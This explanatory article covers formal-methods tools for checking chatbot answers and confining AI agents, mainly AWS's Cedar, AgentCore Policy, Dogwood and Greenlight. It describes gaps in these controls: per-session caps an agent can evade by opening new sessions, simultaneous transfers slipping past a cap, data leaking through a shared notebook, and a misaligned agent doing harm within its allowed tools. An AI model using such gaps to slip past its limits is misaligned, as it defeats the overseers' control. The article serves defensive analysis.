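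When the checker can't confirm an answer, the chatbot can revise it or pass the question to a person. On policies from six businesses, which people had helped to correct, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. On the ConditionalQA questions, ten rounds raised it only from 10.5% to 23.6%. These figures don't show how many of the approved answers were right, because the answers were revised to pass the check. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, a long wait in a chat.

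Correcting the rules by hand seems to help. With uncorrected rules for Ryanair's refund policy, the system approved 11 of 44 correct answers and 2 of 18 wrong ones. After several hours of corrections, it approved 20 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. But the test was small, and only about a third of its questions had been kept out of the correction process.

### A valid proof from the wrong rule

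The solver can prove that an answer follows from the translated rule, but not that the translation is correct. Suppose the language model had defined the second variable in the leave example as all the hours an employee has ever worked for the company. An employee with five years' service who worked only 900 hours in the past year would then qualify. If the chatbot told her she could take leave, the solver would prove it from the faulty rule. The three translations of the answer could still agree, because they all use the same faulty variable. The personnel manager might also miss the error, because both versions of the rule give the same result for every full-time employee with a year's service.

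*Beyond Solver Verdicts*, a September 2026 paper by Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, several of whom work at AWS, measured how well various methods detect this kind of error. The researchers collected 950 translations of 197 problems and used a solver to test whether each was logically equivalent to a reference translation. In 260 cases, the translation was wrong but the solver still gave the expected verdict. For example, if a translation replaces "greater than" with "less than", the solver may still report the formula as satisfiable.

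They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method of detecting a wrong translation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The solver's verdict alone | 0.500 |
| A vote among five sampled translations | 0.863 |
| A language model trained to check translations | 0.961 |

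The first score follows from the design of the test, because a verdict can't distinguish a correct translation from a wrong one when both produce it. The vote did much better, but its score of 0.863 doesn't measure the cross-check in AWS's product, which compares translations from several models and by default withholds approval unless all agree.

The trained checker scored high, but it learned to predict whether a translation matches the reference, and the reference may not capture what a reader would take the English to mean. Singh and colleagues had a panel of language models judge which of a set of disputed translations captured the intended meaning. Against the panel's majority, the trained checker's AUROC was 0.679, lower than the 0.778 of an ordinary language model acting as judge.

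Cook acknowledges that the translation is the weak point, and on the podcast he gave it as the reason for "99%, not 100%". He also said that getting the specification right had been "by far" the hardest part of his work long before language models. He had spent much of his career, he said, on shuttle buses between buildings, trying to get teams to agree on a specification. If he showed three engineers what looked like a bug, one would typically call it a bug and two would say it couldn't happen.

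This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks language models created the problem, but it is less reassuring about the product. In the older practice, at least one person involved could read the logic, whereas a personnel manager depends on the examples and paraphrases the tool shows her. AWS also had to settle the meaning of its policy language only once for all its customers. A company has to do this work for each document it translates, usually without an older system to test the result against.

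Some of the difficulty lies in the documents themselves. Ryanair's policy includes a general statement that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later. The language model first turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions. The checker exposed the mistake because the rules contradicted each other when a passenger had been denied boarding. The policy also offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours, but it doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it, and translating the text into rules can't resolve that ambiguity. On All Things Distributed, Cook listed people's difficulty in agreeing on rules as a major challenge, alongside autoformalization.

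### Better translations, and safer mistakes

One way to test a translation is to reverse it. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a language model turn a formula back into English and then formalize that English. If a solver finds the two formulas equivalent, this is evidence that the first was faithful. If not, the method tries to locate and repair the faulty step. They applied it to Texas laws on transport and on parks and wildlife. But agreement alone is weak evidence. A round-trip check that Singh and colleagues tried on part of their data scored only 0.578, not far above guessing.

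Small models that could make the translations faster and cheaper still get many of them wrong. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about seven billion parameters on translations by a larger one. On FOLIO, a set of short reasoning problems in English, the trained model's first translation was equivalent to the reference 44% of the time, up from 16% before training. With ten attempts, it produced at least one equivalent translation 55% of the time. The model had received the list of variables to use, so it didn't have to choose them itself. The largest current models may do much better.

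In *Safe Autoformalization*, an AWS paper from November 2026, Acar and Goldweber accept that a translation may be imperfect and instead try to make sure that it errs in the safe direction. Their example is the requirement that "all requests to the payment service must be authenticated", for which a language model proposes several formulas. One requires both sides to present certificates and the request to carry a signed token authorizing the payment. A looser one requires only the certificates, and a still looser one accepts any valid credentials.

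A solver arranges these candidates from strict to loose. The method starts from a strict candidate that meets the requirement and moves towards looser ones. At each step it uses a language model to check only whether the extra requests that the looser rule would admit still meet the requirement. In this example, those are requests with certificates but no token. If the service has to follow a card-industry standard that demands payment-specific authorization, the answer should be no, and the search stops at the stricter rule. Only a wrong yes can let through a request that the requirement forbids, since a wrong no just makes the rule stricter than necessary.

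Experts judged all of the method's choices for 20 AWS security requirements to be safe. Taking the most common translation instead was unsafe for five of the 20. Asking the same language model about each candidate as a whole, without the step-by-step comparison, was also unsafe for five, and for six others the model rejected every candidate. For a further 152 requirements, Acar and Goldweber inspected only the choices that a language model had flagged, and confirmed that three were unsafe. Their machine-checked proof that the method is safe assumes that the model's yes answers are always correct.

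Erring on the strict side makes sense for access to a payment service, where a wrong refusal usually does less damage than a wrong approval, but an employee wrongly refused family leave may suffer real harm. Acar and Goldweber's method can also search in the other direction, for the strictest condition that the requirement definitely implies, and a leave chatbot could use both results. Suppose the handbook doesn't say whether paid holidays count towards the 1,250 hours. The chatbot could safely say yes to employees who reach the total without their holidays, and no to those who fall short even with them. It would have to send everyone else to someone with the authority to interpret the rule.

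## Cedar and the limits placed on AI agents, 2023–2026

An AI agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. A request to refund an order, for example, reaches the payment software as an action, an order number and an amount. A checker can test this request directly, whereas it had to translate a chatbot's answer from English first. The rules may still start out in English, but they can be written formally in Cedar, a language AWS released as open source in 2023.

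AWS designed Cedar for ordinary applications, whose developers often scatter permissions through the program code. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, illustrate it with an app for to-do lists, but the same kind of rule works for an agent. Suppose a shop lets an agent handle refunds under these two rules:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount <= 500 };

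forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { resource.underReview };
```

The "principal" is whoever makes the request, here the agent, and the "resource" is the order. The first rule permits refunds of up to $500, and the second forbids refunds on orders under review. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. AWS's older access policies work in much the same way.

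Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error. If the shop's oldest orders have no "underReview" field, the forbid rule produces an error on those orders, Cedar ignores it, and the refund goes through. An error in a forbid rule can therefore grant access that the rule's author meant to deny, while an error in a permit rule can only cause refusals.

A validator catches such mistakes in advance. The developer supplies a schema listing the kinds of data and their fields. If the schema marks "underReview" as optional, the validator rejects any rule that reads the field without first checking that it exists. The author still has to decide what a missing field means. "Forbid if the field exists and is true" passes validation and lets the old orders through, while "forbid unless the field exists and is false" blocks them. If the schema wrongly marks the field as required, the validator accepts the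 original rule, because its guarantee covers only data that fits the schema.

### Proofs about a model, tests of the program

Customers run a version of Cedar written in Rust, and AWS also maintains a much shorter model of it in the proof assistant Lean. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) report in *How We Built Cedar* that they proved that, in the model, a request is always refused if a forbid rule applies to it, the order of the rules never matters, and a rule that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as reading a missing field. The validator alone took 532 lines of model and 4,686 lines of proof.

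Nobody has proved that the Rust program matches the model. Instead, AWS runs both on millions of random inputs and compares the results. The input generator usually creates a schema first, then data and rules that fit it. If it generated the rules and data independently, the rules would mostly refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would exercise little except error handling.

| Method | Bugs found by 2024 |
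|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | 4, all in the validator |
| Comparing the program with the model | 10 |
| Testing the program for expected properties | 11, including 8 in reading and formatting rules |

The proofs and the random tests found different kinds of bugs. One of the four bugs found through the proofs could keep the validator's definition from ever finishing, and random tests would probably have missed it. But the proofs could not have caught mistakes in the code that reads rules from text, because the formal model leaves that code out.

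This is weaker assurance than AWS has for its authorization engine, where it proved the code itself. Disselkoen and colleagues considered running code generated from Lean, but few developers know Lean, and failures would have been hard to trace. They judged that the tools for verifying Rust directly were not yet good enough.

Cedar also has a symbolic compiler, which turns rules into formulas for an SMT solver. The designers restricted the language so that a solver can, in principle, always settle questions about these formulas. In their examples, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average. A developer can run the "A and not B" comparison in both directions to check whether a rewrite changes anything. In one example from Cutler and colleagues, a rewritten rule stopped interns from creating lists but also from seeing the lists they owned. The solver could produce such a request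 as a counterexample. Cutler and colleagues describe the compiler as verified, although Disselkoen and colleagues were still writing its Lean model in 2024.

The ability to compare policies reliably has attracted users outside Amazon to Cedar. NVIDIA cites this as one reason it adopted Cedar in OpenShell, its software for confining agents (Raman, 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*).

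### Checking one call, then a sequence

AWS announced AgentCore Policy, which applies Cedar to agents' tool calls, at the conference VentureBeat covered in December 2025. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against the rules before passing it on. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), teams can write the rules in English and have them converted automatically to Cedar. This conversion brings back the risk of a faulty translation.

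The gateway runs outside the agent's code, so it blocks a forbidden call whether the agent has misunderstood its task, been fooled by a hidden instruction on a web page, or is pursuing some aim of its own. A rule in the agent's prompt does not offer this protection, because the model can fail to follow it.

But Cedar evaluates each call separately, so the shop's $500 limit doesn't stop the agent from refunding $500 ten times. In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a rule that permits a sale of shares only if a sale of the same stock and number of shares was approved within the past hour.

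Rules about sequences are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of a $5,000 cap on transfers. An agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, which stops the third transfer.

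The cap also applies only within a session, a series of calls grouped under one identifier. The caller supplies the identifier, and each new session starts the count from zero. If an agent can open its own sessions, its total across them can exceed the cap without breaking the rule.

AWS's tools for analyzing Cedar rules don't work on Dogwood's conditions about the past. AWS could enforce a rule about a sequence of calls, but it couldn't use those tools to prove in advance what a set of such rules allowed.

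### Two permissions that are dangerous together

Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview in December 2026, is meant to provide that kind of analysis. A language model drafts rules from material a company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. According to Pogorelec, automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and looks for paths to resources the agent isn't supposed to reach. The team can see which recorded calls a change would have blocked before accepting it. The agent can use only the tools and network destinations that the team has approved.

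Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) ("AWS launches Greenlight"), says that a solver examines the possible orders of tool calls before the rules take effect and looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. Millward's *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (2026) also describes the search for dangerous combinations.

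Suppose a support agent is allowed to read customer records and email anyone, and needs both permissions to do its job. To look for leaks, a checker has to track whether the agent has read a record yet. An email sent before then is harmless, but one sent afterward could carry the record's contents to a stranger. When the checker searches for a sequence in which an email follows a read, it finds one only two calls long. Examining each permission separately would never reveal that sequence.

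The company could forbid the agent to send email after it has read a record. The checker can then prove that no sequence of calls, however long, sends an email after a read. The proof uses the same kind of invariant as a proof about a loop. The statement "No email has followed a read" is true at the start, and every permitted call keeps it true.

The agent can no longer look up a customer's order and reply to her. A looser rule might allow email only to the address on a record the agent has read. But an agent that has read two records could then send one customer the other's details, so the company also has to limit each session to one customer. If the agent can also write to a shared notebook, it could copy a record there, and a later session could email that record out. The checker finds that route only if someone has specified that text can travel through the notebook.

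### Garman's 35%

Matt Garman, AWS's chief executive, presented Greenlight. He argued that tiny error rates ruin long tasks, and Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, quotes him as saying that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35%. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the figure is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368

or about 37%, so Garman was close. Real errors may well not be independent. An agent that misunderstands its task will make many related errors in one run, and the same average error rate then leaves more of the other runs free of errors. Agents can also notice some mistakes and correct them.

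The calculation is a poor guide to what Greenlight would change, however, because most errors don't break a rule. Suppose one error in five does, and the checkpoint stops all of those. The chance of completing 1,000 steps without breaking a rule rises from 82% to 100%. But the other errors still happen at a rate of 0.08% per step, so the chance of a run with no errors rises only from 37% to 45%. Even this increase depends on the agent finding a permitted way to continue after each refusal.

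Garman also said that the logic proves "there is no chance of misinterpretation", but it can't, because a language model drafts the rules from documents in English. These claims are Garman's and the company's, and neither Mzekandaba's nor Pogorelec's report on the launch mentions Cook. Cook had made his own case for restricting agents before Greenlight appeared.

### Cook's envelope

Cook calls the limits on an agent an "envelope", meaning a set of properties that must hold whatever the agent does inside it. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that a specification should deliberately leave things open, so that a programmer or a language model can meet it in different ways. He described AgentCore Policy as a formal specification of such an envelope. On All Things Distributed, he described the full plan for a field like banking, which is to specify the envelopes, use a system like AgentCore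 to hold agents inside them, and reason about how the agents behave together, so that "bad things don't happen and good things eventually do happen".

Cook gave his reasons in an interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026). Organizations control people partly through procedures and the fear of punishment, but agents don't fear jail. A person reviewing everything written by a thousand coding agents would be bound to miss things. Cook would rather have people define terms like "confidentiality" and "availability" in temporal logic, which can express what must always or eventually be true. Tools would then check an agent's commands and programs against these definitions before they run. If people later disliked a rule, they could change it and replay past actions to see what would have happened.

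A checkpoint can block an agent's bad actions but can't make it do anything useful, and an agent that does nothing stays within every limit. Cook's early work on Terminator was about whether good things eventually happen. He told Software Engineering Daily that he took it up after a Windows developer in his carpool kept using the word "eventually". Proving that an agent eventually finishes its task would require assumptions about how the agent behaves, and a language model has no specification to supply them. AWS plans to add rules to Dogwood about what must eventually happen.

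Combining agents creates further problems. Cook gives the example of a bank whose agents must not share information between its consumer and investment arms. Each agent might obey its own rules while information passes between them through a file that both can open. AWS already analyzes how data flows through its services, and Cook suggested that other organizations could do the same for agents connected to databases. But ordinary code limits where a service can send data, whereas anyone analyzing an agent cautiously has to assume that whatever it reads could end up anywhere its tools can reach. Many useful designs would fail that test. Greenlight doesn't yet support systems of several agents, though AWS plans to add them.

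### What falls outside the rules

Some of Greenlight's limits come from its assumptions. According to Dickson, AWS's documentation openly describes these limits. The analysis assumes that tools report their actions accurately, so if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the consequences. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't apply to another spelling. The analysis returns no answer to some questions. The permissions check covers only the gateway that the customer names, and does not establish that the agent can't reach a different one.

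A careful company can reduce these risks by testing its tools and closing off other routes, but harms that nobody wrote down are harder to guard against. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Cook said the scariest failures are those in which an agent is "technically authorised to do something its designers never intended". He claimed that formal verification eliminates this danger "by proving no such risk can exist". That claim is too strong, because a proof can rule out unintended actions only if they violate a stated property, and the designers in his example had not stated what they intended. The Lean proofs he and a colleague cite for AgentCore Policy concern the policy language, so they don't show that a customer's rules are the right ones.

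Cook gave a better answer when Software Engineering Daily asked whether people would have to foresee every situation in which an agent might get into trouble. He said yes, people have to decide what to allow, but a formula can cover infinitely many cases, and tools can pick out revealing examples for a committee to consider. If the shop's manager saw an example with ten refunds on one order, she would notice a danger she hadn't thought of.

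Such examples can vary only what the formulas describe, though. A call to send an email has a structured recipient, but the message is ordinary text. If the rules cover only recipients, no generated example will show the agent misleading a customer about her legal rights. A company could check the text with a tool like Automated Reasoning checks, but it would have to translate the text from English, a step that structured calls avoid.

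Because access is denied by default, the company doesn't have to list every tool the agent must not touch. But the agent can still do harm with the tools it has. If its aims differ from its owner's, it could approve the wrong refunds, all under $500, or write code with a subtle flaw. The company can't learn a model's aims from AgentCore Policy or Greenlight. They only limit the damage, and they limit it less as the company gives the agent broader tools. If a rule permits an agent to run programs, the company can infer little from it about what those programs will do. Cook's group is building a framework called Strata to verify properties of code that agents write and run, but someone again has to state those properties.

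The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked whether formal methods could guarantee that a very capable AI would not hack its way out of a sealed environment. Kathleen Fisher thought they would help if the only goal was to contain it. Cook said that his field was now pushing to isolate AI, and that he had come straight from a meeting about it. But he also expected people to respond to added safety by taking more risks, saying that "every safety technology just allows us to push even harder". He said that people drive faster in safer cars, and that a company he once worked for gave up a protection against faulty device drivers because it made some games run too slowly.

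AWS is selling Greenlight on much the same basis. Most companies have a person review an agent's critical decisions, and Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, presents Greenlight as a way to avoid the resulting delays. A reviewer may miss violations that a checkpoint would catch, but can notice when a permitted action is a bad idea. A company that replaces its reviewers with Greenlight could therefore have fewer rule violations but more harm that its rules don't cover.
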